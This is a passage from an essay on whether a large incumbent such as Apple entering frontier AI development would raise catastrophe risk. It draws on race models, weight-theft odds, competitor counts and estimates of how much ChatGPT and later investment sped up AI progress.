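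American officials made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles by about 1961. It had four, and the United States had about 40. The Soviet Union, also afraid of being behind, built the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because it assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning such weapons, although President Nixon had closed the American programme. Beijing could similarly mistake a commercial decision by Apple for part of a national mobilisation, especially if Washington had encouraged the decision.

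AI differs from these cases because Chinese companies are known to build strong models. Beijing's aim is less clear. It may be racing to build AGI, or it may mainly want the world to use Chinese models. The House chairs' evidence fits the second aim better, since it includes a directive from China's State Council to build an open-source ecosystem with "international influence". If Beijing mainly wants market share, building more American frontier models would be an odd response. But intelligence can also underestimate a rival, as when American officials thought that the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb.

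In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Scott Alexander pointed out that nobody remembers which country won the race for electricity or cars, because others soon had them too. If AI is like those technologies, a country two years behind has slightly worse AI and can catch up. A small lead is decisive only if AI at some threshold begins to improve itself extremely fast, and Alexander thought the winner would probably lose control of it in that case. So people who want to race should worry about safety more than anyone. He allowed that a modest lead might decide the outcome of a badly timed war. Armed forces plan for that case, so his argument is more persuasive against a general race than against the Pentagon's wish for good suppliers.

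### Theft and the number of developers

The House chairs say that Chinese developers have used fraudulent accounts to distil American frontier models. Yusuf Mahmood, who testified to Congress in April that China was about seven months behind, also attributed much of its success to theft. If they are right, another American frontier developer might not increase the country's lead. Suppose Apple's entry moved American progress forward by one month. The seven-month lead would grow to eight if Chinese developers learned nothing from it. But if they kept up by copying, the lead would stay at seven months and dangerous models would arrive a month earlier in both countries.

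A thief who obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would not need to copy its outputs. Moolenaar has called frontier weights the most sensitive part of an AI system and wants companies to train all frontier models inside the United States (House Select Committee on China). Each new developer is another place to steal weights from. If every developer had a 5% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be 30% with seven developers and 34% with eight. If the eighth were an incumbent whose models were six months behind the frontier, it would add little to this risk, because China already has models about that good.

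*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research group Forethought, considers the opposite policy of merging all Western developers into one. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to defend them, probably with help from government specialists. But some of the risk depends on the total number of people and buildings, which might not fall. A single project would be a more tempting target, so China might attack it harder and earlier, before its defences were ready. The government could also require strong security from several companies without merging them. Forethought thinks a single project's weights would be harder to steal but that rivals would try harder, and it can't tell which effect is larger.

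Forethought is just as unsure whether merging Western AI projects would help in the race with China. Combining the West's computing power might produce a bigger lead, which the United States could later use to slow down. But China might merge its own projects in response, and a large state project might be slow and bureaucratic. A government that had created the project to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause. Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would give too few people too much power.

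That conclusion supports having several developers rather than one, but it gives little guidance on whether to add an eighth to seven. Seven independent companies already give the public most of the protection against concentrated power that competition can offer, and an eighth would have its own staff and buildings to protect. An incumbent can instead supply computing power to an existing developer, as Amazon does with Anthropic, which strengthens American frontier AI without creating another set of model weights to guard. The disadvantage of this arrangement became clear in March, when the Pentagon dropped Anthropic and Amazon had no equally good model of its own to offer.

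## How entry changes the number of competitors, and what the number does to safety

An incumbent that takes part in frontier AI, as Amazon did by funding Anthropic, doesn't always add one competitor. It may buy a developer that would have been a rival, fund one that would otherwise have shut down, or discourage another from starting.

### Counting competitors

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it absorbed a laboratory that might have become a rival, but it also helped to create several competitors. The purchase worried people. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first", and that December they and others founded OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's staff left to found Anthropic in 2021, and Musk, who had fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Three of today's leading developers therefore exist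 partly because Google moved early, although other competitors might have emerged in their place.

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI first held down the number of competitors and later let it rise. Its first billion dollars, in 2019, helped OpenAI pay to train much larger models. In return, Microsoft got a licence to OpenAI's technology, which gave it little reason to build its own, and the contract restricted it from pursuing AGI independently. When the two companies renegotiated in October 2025, Microsoft got about 27% of OpenAI and the freedom to compete with it. Within weeks, Mustafa Suleyman had set up a team at Microsoft to work on superintelligence.

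Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024. Court filings reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, with no voting rights or board seat. Both sell computing power to Anthropic, so they gain from its growth even when it takes customers from their own models. Their money probably raised the number of frontier developers, because few other investors could have paid for so many chips.

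Late starters have sometimes reduced the number of competitors, because the quickest way for a large company to get an experienced team is to hire one from a smaller competitor. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection. Amazon and Google made similar deals that summer with the founders of Adept and Character.AI. All three start-ups had trained their own large models, and all three stopped competing at the frontier after the deals.

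Avinash Dixit showed in 1980 that a company can deter a rival by building a large factory before the rival decides whether to enter the market. The rival may stay away because the money is already spent, so the company will use the factory and compete hard. A data centre can deter rivals in the same way.

Suppose frontier AI will earn $60 billion in total, split equally among its developers, and each must spend $10 billion to enter. Start-ups will keep entering until there are six developers, who just break even. If an incumbent enters early, it takes one of the six places and a start-up stays out. But if it enters after six start-ups have spent their money, there will be seven developers, because none of the six can get its $10 billion back by leaving. The seventh expects to earn only $8.6 billion from AI, so it would enter only for another reason, such as protecting a search engine or a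 phone business. By this reasoning, an incumbent that will enter sooner or later adds fewer competitors by entering early.

Deterrence looks weak in AI so far, though. Anthropic and xAI both started after Google had become a leader, and investors gave them billions because they expected the market to grow. The example also assumes that an early incumbent doesn't inspire anyone to start a rival, but Google did.

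### The gap between the leader and the next developer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain ability to build AI and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

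A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. Enmity measures how much the team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who wins.

Suppose the leader has an ability of 0.9, the second team has 0.7, everyone knows this, and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses complete safety, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below 0.8. That raises its chance of success from zero to nearly 80%, so the leader must cut its own safety to stay ahead. The leader can stop cutting at 0.2, because the second team could then win only by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader's safety therefore equals its lead in ability over the second team, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

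Lower enmity lets the leader be safer. If enmity is 0.5, the second team gets half the value of the leader's success. When the leader's safety is 0.4 and the gap is 0.2, the second team expects 0.2 whether it lets the leader win or cuts its own safety to 0.2 and overtakes. It gains nothing by overtaking, so the leader can keep its safety at 0.4. In general, the leader's safety is the gap divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

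The number of teams matters because it affects the gap in ability between the top two. If abilities fall at random between 0 and μ, *n* teams divide that range into *n* + 1 intervals of equal average length, so the average gap is μ/(*n* + 1). Going from two teams to five halves the gap, from a third of the range to a sixth. A larger μ means that ability counts for more in the race and skipping precautions counts for less. The table applies the formula Armstrong and colleagues derived for average risk, with enmity set to 1.

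| Number of teams | Average gap, as a share of the range | Risk of disaster if μ = 1 | Risk of disaster if μ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 19% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% | 26% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 39% |
| 7 | 1/8 | 88% | 48% |
| 8 | 1/9 | 89% | 52% |

A third team adds seven or eight percentage points to the risk, while an eighth adds between one and four. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody can measure μ for AI. But they suggest that anyone worried about the number of competitors had more reason to object to new developers in 2015 than in 2026.

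The effect also depends on what the teams know. If each team knows only its own ability, weak teams cut safety most, because strong teams expect to win anyway. An extra team can then reduce the risk by making a weak winner less likely. With enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.5% when μ is 6, but raises it from 56% to 72% when μ is 1. AI companies can test one another's released models, so the case where all teams know one another's abilities is probably more realistic, at least for those models.

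### An entrant that is much stronger or weaker

An incumbent with Apple's money is hardly a random draw, which is how the table treats each new team. Suppose the leader has an ability of 0.9, the next team has 0.8 and enmity is 1, so the leader's safety is 0.1.

| Entrant's ability | Gap between the top two after entry | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
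| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The entrant makes things worse only if its ability is between 0.8 and 1.0, so that it differs from the old leader by less than the old leader's lead over the runner-up. A weaker entrant changes nothing because it would not win, and a much stronger one has enough of a lead to be careful. So a company that deliberately stays six months behind the frontier does no harm in this model if someone else is only four months behind.

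The most harmful entrant is one that catches up with the leader but can't pull far ahead. Any incumbent that reaches the frontier is likely to be in that position for a while, since even Google has not pulled far ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic. Perhaps an incumbent that had put all its resources into AI in 2015 could have built a long lead, but this would have improved safety only if the company had used the lead for that purpose. Armstrong and colleagues assume that it would, because the leader in their model gains nothing more by winning sooner.

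Investors also change the gap between the leader and the second team, widening it if they back the leader and narrowing it if they back the second team. When Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023, OpenAI was ahead, so in this model the investment left OpenAI less room for precautions.

A stake in a competitor also lowers enmity. If Microsoft cares only about profit and would otherwise get nothing from an OpenAI victory, owning 27% of OpenAI reduces its enmity from 1 to 0.73. With OpenAI leading by a gap of 0.2 and Microsoft second, OpenAI could keep a safety level of 0.27 instead of 0.20. If Microsoft were leading, the stake would not help, because the leader's safety level depends on the second team's enmity and OpenAI owns no part of Microsoft. Google's 14% stake in Anthropic would have an even smaller effect.

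Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a broader way of sharing the prize, in which every company promises to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If each company pledges half of those profits and considers a donation half as bad as a disaster, the effective enmity falls by a third. They found that companies often gain by joining the agreement, especially when the race is most dangerous. But the promise takes effect only if every competitor signs, so a new entrant that refused could undo it.

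### When the entrant brings new money

Armstrong and colleagues gave each team a fixed ability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In this model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more companies, each puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

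They also found a critical number of companies above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns negative for a company, once the risk of disaster is counted. The companies race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026) that a company that stays out still suffers if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win.

More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. They also reduce the risk of disaster when the number of companies is below the critical number, because each company can do more safety work while also moving faster, but they increase the risk when the number is above it.

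An incumbent that brings new money changes both the number of companies and the total pool. For example, an eighth company might bring $100 billion to a race in which seven companies already have $100 billion each. Splitting the original $700 billion eight ways would raise the risk. The new $100 billion then restores each company's share to $100 billion. This offsets some of the harm, and might outweigh it, if eight is below the critical number, but makes things worse if eight is above it. An incumbent that funds an existing developer avoids the extra split, so its investment reduces the risk whenever the number of companies is low enough.

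Nobody knows the critical number of competitors for AI. The heads of several companies have said publicly that they fear a catastrophe but can't stop alone. They would say this if there were more competitors than the critical number, but they might also say it if there were fewer, since a company can fear a disaster and still expect to gain on average.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each new laboratory has its own computing power, which is closer to what an incumbent brings. The paper covers a takeoff period, from when AI can automate machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A laboratory that finishes sooner has a better chance of a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory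 ruins them all.

Gan calculates a "hurdle", the percentage by which each month of delay must reduce accumulated risk before a laboratory will accept the delay. For *N* laboratories, the hurdle is *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π. The discount rate, *r*, measures impatience and is 0.25% a month. Gan multiplies it by *N* because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term is the incentive to race, in which κ (7.5% a month) measures how much finishing earlier improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three laboratories, π is one half, so the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3% a month.

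| Laboratories | Hurdle per month of delay | Computing spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, not from an estimate based on data. Gan fitted the contest so that three laboratories would race at the scenario's speed. The useful part is the comparison between rows. A fifth laboratory makes no difference, but only because four already spend all their computing on capability, except a fixed 5% for safety.

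The calculation also assumes that each laboratory becomes less dangerous as others join, so the total danger at a given speed stays the same. Gan also tried assuming that each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Some laboratories then slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in every case as the number goes from one to five.

Removing one of three laboratories lowers the chance of catastrophe by 22 percentage points, while a common speed limit for all three lowers it by 69. If these figures are even roughly right, whether an incumbent would obey such a limit matters much more than whether it enters. The limit in the table almost stops capability research, but a milder one that allows a delay of at most 12 months still reduces the risk to 47%, below the level for two racing laboratories.

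OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but, as Gan points out, sets no limit on speed. Microsoft, Amazon and Apple have not signed it. In Gan's model, laboratories partly undo extra safety work by racing faster. When all three laboratories must devote 25% of their computing to safety instead of 5%, the risk falls to about 54%, while the share they use for capability rises from 50% to 75%.

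The risk also depends on how much a company already has to lose. Gan assumed that the prize is three times as valuable as what each laboratory keeps if it survives without winning. The two might be equal for an incumbent with a large business that a catastrophe would destroy. If they were equal for all three laboratories, the hurdle would fall from 8.3% to 4.5%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%. By this calculation, three competitors with much to lose are slightly safer than two with less. This is probably the best theoretical reason to prefer an incumbent to a start-up, but it no longer applies if AI threatens the incumbent's business and the incumbent must win to keep it.

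### Whether competitors follow one that slows down

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about a single careful company. In their model, if one company can credibly commit to spending more on safety, its competitors slow down too. They see a possible role for a cautious public developer for the same reason. An incumbent could perhaps play that role if investors and rivals believed its promise, but a company that had entered to protect its profits would find it difficult to convince them.

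In Gan's model, how laboratories respond when one slows slightly depends on how many are competing. The others slow too only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each keeps without winning, where *N* is the number of laboratories. With two laboratories this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. The threshold rises to 3 with three laboratories, 8 with four, and 48 with eight. A company that holds back is therefore more likely to make its competitors speed up in a crowded race. This effect of entry is separate from the difficulty of getting more companies to sign an agreement.

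*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines whether two companies can hold back for years without an agreement. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. If the better of the two AI models gets ahead of what safety researchers can handle, both companies face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits.

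Both companies race when the risk is low. When it is high, getting ahead isn't worth the danger, so they keep pace with safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. In one example from this middle range, a company with a small lead considers slowing down. If its rival will also slow down once it has caught up, both can continue safely forever. If the rival will race regardless, the leader races too, because racing is worth 0.3448 times its initial profits and slowing down is worth 0.3396, a difference of 1.5%.

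In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which allows only two companies, cooperation starts with the leader waiting while the company behind develops at full speed until it catches up. The leader may tolerate one such wait. If incumbents entered one after another, each starting from behind, the leader might have to give up its advantage several times, and at some point it would probably prefer to race. This favours having all the entrants arrive early, or together, but it is an extension of their argument and not a result they proved.

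Secrecy makes cooperation harder because a company that speeds up in private gains a lead before its rival notices. If safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed and new models stay hidden for four months, a company that cheats can get two months of full-speed progress ahead. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators see unreleased models. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another's ability. The conclusions differ because everyone in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model chooses only once, so a team learns from the information only how much safety it must give up. When companies choose repeatedly, they can also use the information to respond to cheating, and the prospect of that response discourages it. Repeated choice fits the AI industry better.

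### When waiting is selfish

In the models so far, competition makes companies go too fast. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that it can also make them go too slowly. In its model, two companies have AI systems that may be unsafe. Each can release its system now, or test it privately and decide later. A release shows the whole market whether the system is safe, and the company can withdraw it if it isn't. The first company to release wins a larger share of the market, and each company pays for only part of the harm it causes.

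If the risk is fairly low, both companies may release too early for fear of losing customers. If it is somewhat higher, each may wait for the other to release first and discover the problems, even when they would earn more in total if both released. If it is very high, neither releases, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

The danger of a rush grows when the two systems are likely to have the same flaws. Going first is most profitable if both systems are safe, because the early company then has a head start over a real competitor. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe, both are safe 64% of the time when their flaws are unrelated and 80% of the time when they share all their flaws. An incumbent that copies or licenses a leader's technology may therefore add to the pressure to release early, as well as inheriting the leader's mistakes.

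In the model, late entry resembles free-riding because the company that waits learns about faults from its rival's customers. That may be accurate for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but it doesn't apply to an irreversible disaster, because there would be no second period in which to use the lesson. The model, like Qi's, also concerns the decision to release rather than the decision to enter.

### People who fall behind

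A company that enters late may take more risks to catch up. Microsoft did something like this with its Bing chatbot in 2023. In theory, the temptation is greatest when the race is nearly over. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated 100 developers that copied whichever strategies earned the most. Ignoring safety made a developer 1.5 times as fast but risked a setback that could wipe out its gains. When the finish was near and the chance of a setback was between 33% and 78%, unsafe developers took over even though everyone would have been better off acting safely. When the finish was far off, profits along the way mattered more than the final prize, and safe developers usually did better. An incumbent that waits until AGI seems close would be joining the more dangerous kind of race.

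Until recently, there was little evidence about how people behave in such a race. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. They played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split them.

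Unsafe choices raised the chance of a setback, which reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, for a player who always chose Unsafe. The setback applied only to a player who won or tied, and it took away everything that player had earned. People still often chose Unsafe, even though in the 90% version two players who always did so would each lose everything nine times out of ten, while two who always chose Safe could expect about 59 points each.

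The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general willingness to gamble did not predict their choices. The findings about competition came from later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable result was that, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

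The effect in the paper's title is much weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant (p = 0.113) when the researchers left out each player's first choice. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the effect reversed, and those ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, if anything.

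Neither player in the experiment entered late. Both started level, and one fell behind because of the players' choices. The losing player also had little to fear from a setback, because setbacks could only happen to someone who caught up, whereas a real company in third place can cause an accident and suffer the consequences. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a late entrant would be reckless, but better evidence that one company's recklessness spreads to others. An incumbent that cut corners to catch up might do most of its damage by leading its competitors to cut corners too.

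Every race in the experiment had two players, so the results provide no evidence about larger groups. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more companies, but its players are language models, which follow more extreme strategies than people do.

### What the models leave out

In most of these models, the number of competitors is fixed before the race starts. A researcher can use them to compare a race of seven with a race of eight, but not to work out how an incumbent's decision changes who else enters. If Apple's entry kept out a start-up, the right comparison would be between two races of eight with different companies.

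Several of the models also assume that only the leader can do serious harm. AI systems a few months behind the leader's can now do such harm too, so a company that enters behind the frontier can be dangerous even if it doesn't affect the leader's decisions, particularly if it lets anyone download its systems.

But an entrant may also add to shared knowledge about safety. Fudenberg and Koh assume that this knowledge grows at the same rate however many companies there are. If companies of equal size each did and published the same amount of safety research, eight would produce about 14% more than seven. In their model, faster progress on safety makes both companies more willing to hold back. An incumbent that mainly hired safety researchers away from Anthropic and Google DeepMind would add much less, because experienced researchers are scarce.

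Some safety work also makes a product better, and competition can speed up that work. The training on human ratings that Paul Christiano's team developed made language models more useful as well as better behaved, so companies had a commercial reason to adopt it. The models of competition apply best to precautions that customers can't see and that delay a release, such as months of testing for a rare failure.

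In nearly all of the models, success means avoiding a disaster, so the ideal number of developers tends to be one. These models leave out the danger of concentrated power, which was Forethought's main reason for preferring several developers.

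## How far entry speeds up AI, and whether the time is paid back

An incumbent's entry can make powerful AI arrive sooner, besides adding to the number of developers. The best-documented case began on 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google and Microsoft changed their plans within weeks, and people in AI safety were soon arguing about how much time the world had lost.

### What Google and Microsoft did

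Google saw ChatGPT as a threat to its search engine. Its managers declared a "code red" in December 2022, and chief executive Sundar Pichai asked founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin to help plan a response. In January 2023 The New York Times described an internal presentation about releasing AI products faster. Under a fast-track process called the Green Lane, Google would press the employees who check that its technology is fair and ethical to approve new AI more quickly. It would also look for ways to let the teams building AI review their own work, and "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted in a release.

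Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models became more powerful. That same month Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told Time magazine that AI was close to being able to damage civilisation deeply, and urged his competitors to be more careful. In April Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to speed up their work.

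Microsoft agreed in January to invest a reported $10 billion more in OpenAI. In February it built an early version of GPT-4 into Bing, five weeks before OpenAI released the model.

Neither company was new to AI, but after ChatGPT both put far more of their staff and money into it and released models to customers sooner. Of these changes, only the extra staff and money could improve the models. When Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March, it was mostly releasing technology it already had.

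### From billions of dollars to weeks

Oliver Habryka estimated in early 2023 that ChatGPT had done as much to advance AI as $10 billion of extra investment. He put total investment in AI that year at $200–500 billion and thought that good and bad years differed by about half. He guessed that about half of that difference, or $50–125 billion, depended on which products succeeded. His estimate therefore required ChatGPT, by far the most successful product, to account for only 8–20% of that amount.

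Paul Christiano thought this gave one release too much credit. By the same reasoning, GPT-3, the transformer and Microsoft's willingness to back OpenAI could each account for billions, and these amounts would add up to more than the total. He later withdrew part of this objection. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes can each move it by $10 billion, because some raise it while others lower it.

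He kept his other objection, that the investment would have come anyway. He argued that ChatGPT drew attention because models had become much better than most people realised, and that people would have found this out by the time GPT-4 appeared. He thought Habryka should have asked how much sooner the investment came because of ChatGPT.

Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total investment by 2–5%. He guessed that such a rise would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. A simple calculation, which is not his, shows why the effect is so small, assuming that investment doubles every year anyway and drives half of all progress.

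| Rise in investment | How far ahead of schedule investment gets | How much sooner AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 weeks | 0.7 weeks |
| 5% | 3.7 weeks | 1.8 weeks |
| 6% | 4.4 weeks | 2.2 weeks |
| 25% | 16.7 weeks | 8.4 weeks |

The first two rows cover Christiano's range. Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that each dollar would count three to five times as much. That raises 2–5% to 6–25%, the range in the last two rows. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between large companies much worse. Including that, he expected AGI to arrive 8 to 16 weeks sooner. Christiano's overall estimate was 1 to 4 weeks, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

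Another participant doubted Habryka's total, pointing out that if four large companies each invested $50 billion, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment. The participant guessed that the major companies were investing about $50 billion combined. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of roughly $150 billion in 2023, including warehouses and offices, so a lower total seems more likely. If the total was $100 billion, ChatGPT's $10 billion was a 10% rise, and the calculation gives three and a half weeks.

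### When products come early

In mid-2023, a critic of Anthropic made a similar argument about that start-up, guessing that over nine months its existence had brought powerful AI forward by three to five months. The critic said that without Anthropic, OpenAI could have rested for a while after ChatGPT and again after GPT-4, because no other company had released models of that quality. Instead, OpenAI had to respond to features such as Claude's ability to read about 75,000 words at once. The critic also thought that OpenAI had probably released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier because of Anthropic. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and did not release it until March 2023, but this is still possible because a company can hurry its rivals before it sells anything.

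The person answering the critic was ambivalent about companies like Anthropic but doubted that releasing products earlier would bring AGI forward by the same amount. They argued that if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back for three months, its researchers would have kept working and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive when it arrived. In their view, the established developers already had enough money to work at nearly full speed.

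The effect on investors is harder to judge. If they need a set amount of time to move their money after first noticing a technology, noticing three months later delays all the investment that follows. If they respond mainly to how good the best models are, they would have caught up soon after GPT-4 appeared. The critic's opponent expected something in between, and added that governments would also have noticed later, which is a disadvantage of delay.

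The critic replied that three months was a minimum because early products bring in money and recruits, which speed up later work. But the money and recruits would have come before AGI anyway, so getting them three months sooner brings AGI forward by three months at most. It also counts against the critic that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the rush that followed ChatGPT could change when GPT-4 was released but not when it was trained.

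### What has happened since

The four companies' capital spending hardly changed in the year after ChatGPT, partly because Amazon was building fewer warehouses. It then rose to roughly $250 billion in 2024 and $410 billion in 2025, and the companies plan to spend more than $720 billion in 2026. Revenue has grown even faster. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate when Todd added up the figures in 2026.

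Habryka's $10 billion looks tiny next to a boom on this scale. But the boom also supports Christiano's point about timing, because a technology that earns this much would have attracted investors whenever they discovered it. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If it would have set off the same boom, ChatGPT brought the boom forward by at most 15 weeks. AGI comes the full 15 weeks sooner only if everything that drives progress moved forward too, and 15 weeks is close to the top of Habryka's range. If only a quarter of progress depends on what moved, AGI comes about four weeks sooner, which is the top of Christiano's range. Later events make an effect of much more than four months hard to defend, but they don't settle the dispute.

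In 2023, both sides of the argument about Anthropic discussed whether it was making OpenAI hurry. They missed that a new developer's largest effect on the pace of AI may come years after it starts, through its own research. By 2026 Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year, by Todd's account, and its own models were competing to be the best.

Progress has sped up as well. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete by how long those tasks take skilled people. The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that this length was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with about threefold before 2024. It links the faster pace to developers' heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains models on scored tasks, and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. This slowdown had not happened by November 2026, when METR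 published its latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

The incumbents that rushed in after ChatGPT deserve only part of the credit for this. OpenAI released the first widely used model trained heavily in this way, o1, in September 2024. But it had relied on Microsoft's money and data centres, so Microsoft's partial entry probably did more to advance frontier AI in those years than Google's early chatbots did.

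The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for Apple. If Apple matched Amazon's 2026 budget, it would add about 30% to the four companies' combined spending, which is growing by nearly 80% a year. If spending drives half of progress, AGI would arrive nearly three months sooner. But chips are scarce, and if four fifths of those Apple bought would otherwise have gone to other AI developers, the real increase would be only 6% and AGI would arrive less than three weeks sooner. The effect would be smaller still while Apple's models were well behind the best.

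### Whether progress slows down afterwards

Christiano expected the world to get back about half of any time lost in this way. To see how, suppose a company does an extra month of research this year, and the industry's total research effort doubles every two years regardless. In two years, the industry could do the same work in half a month, so the head start would shrink to half a month. After four years, it would be about a week.

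A researcher at AI Impacts replied to Christiano with preliminary data on AI and other technologies. The researcher had compared two simple accounts of progress. In the first, a technology follows a trend that depends only on the date, and each new product lands somewhat above or below it. If a model arrives six months early, a quiet period follows and the technology soon returns to the trend. In the second, advances come at random and each builds on the last, so a model that arrives six months early makes everything after it six months earlier too.

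The data fitted the second account better. A large advance seemed to have no effect on the percentage rate of later progress, which suggests that the world gets none of the time back. The researcher warned that the dataset was small and probably incomplete, and that nobody had done rigorous statistics on it. Most of the trends were exponential, with no sign of slowing, so the dataset probably included few technologies that were running out of easy improvements. The data also concerned sudden advances in a technology, whereas an incumbent's entry is mainly a change in spending. Christiano's estimate of one half is unlikely to hold exactly, but this is weak evidence for lowering it to zero.

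AI Impacts' later search for catch-up growth also counted against the overhang argument. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (December 2023) examined several hundred graphs for a technology that an outside event had halted while its inputs kept improving, and that then jumped back to its old trend. The closest example was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939 while engines kept improving. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but it did not quite return to its earlier trend.

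Nuclear power is one field outside AI where people expect little catch-up. Reactors were getting steadily cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. If they expected costs to fall to where the old trend would have brought them by now, they would hope for a factor of about a million.

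AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare: temporary bans tend to last, investors and students leave a field that governments have restricted, and suppliers stop improving parts that nobody is buying. These reasons apply well to a ban on AI but poorly to Apple's decision to wait, because other companies keep buying chips and training researchers while Apple waits, and Apple keeps its cash. The search therefore weakens the case against a general pause more than the case against one company's delay.

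### When AI does the research

Christiano's half depends on research effort growing at its own pace, through hiring and new chips. If AI does much of the research, a developer whose models are a month ahead also has AI researchers that are a month ahead, and its head start no longer shrinks. By late 2026 there was evidence that this was starting to happen.

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is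 Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

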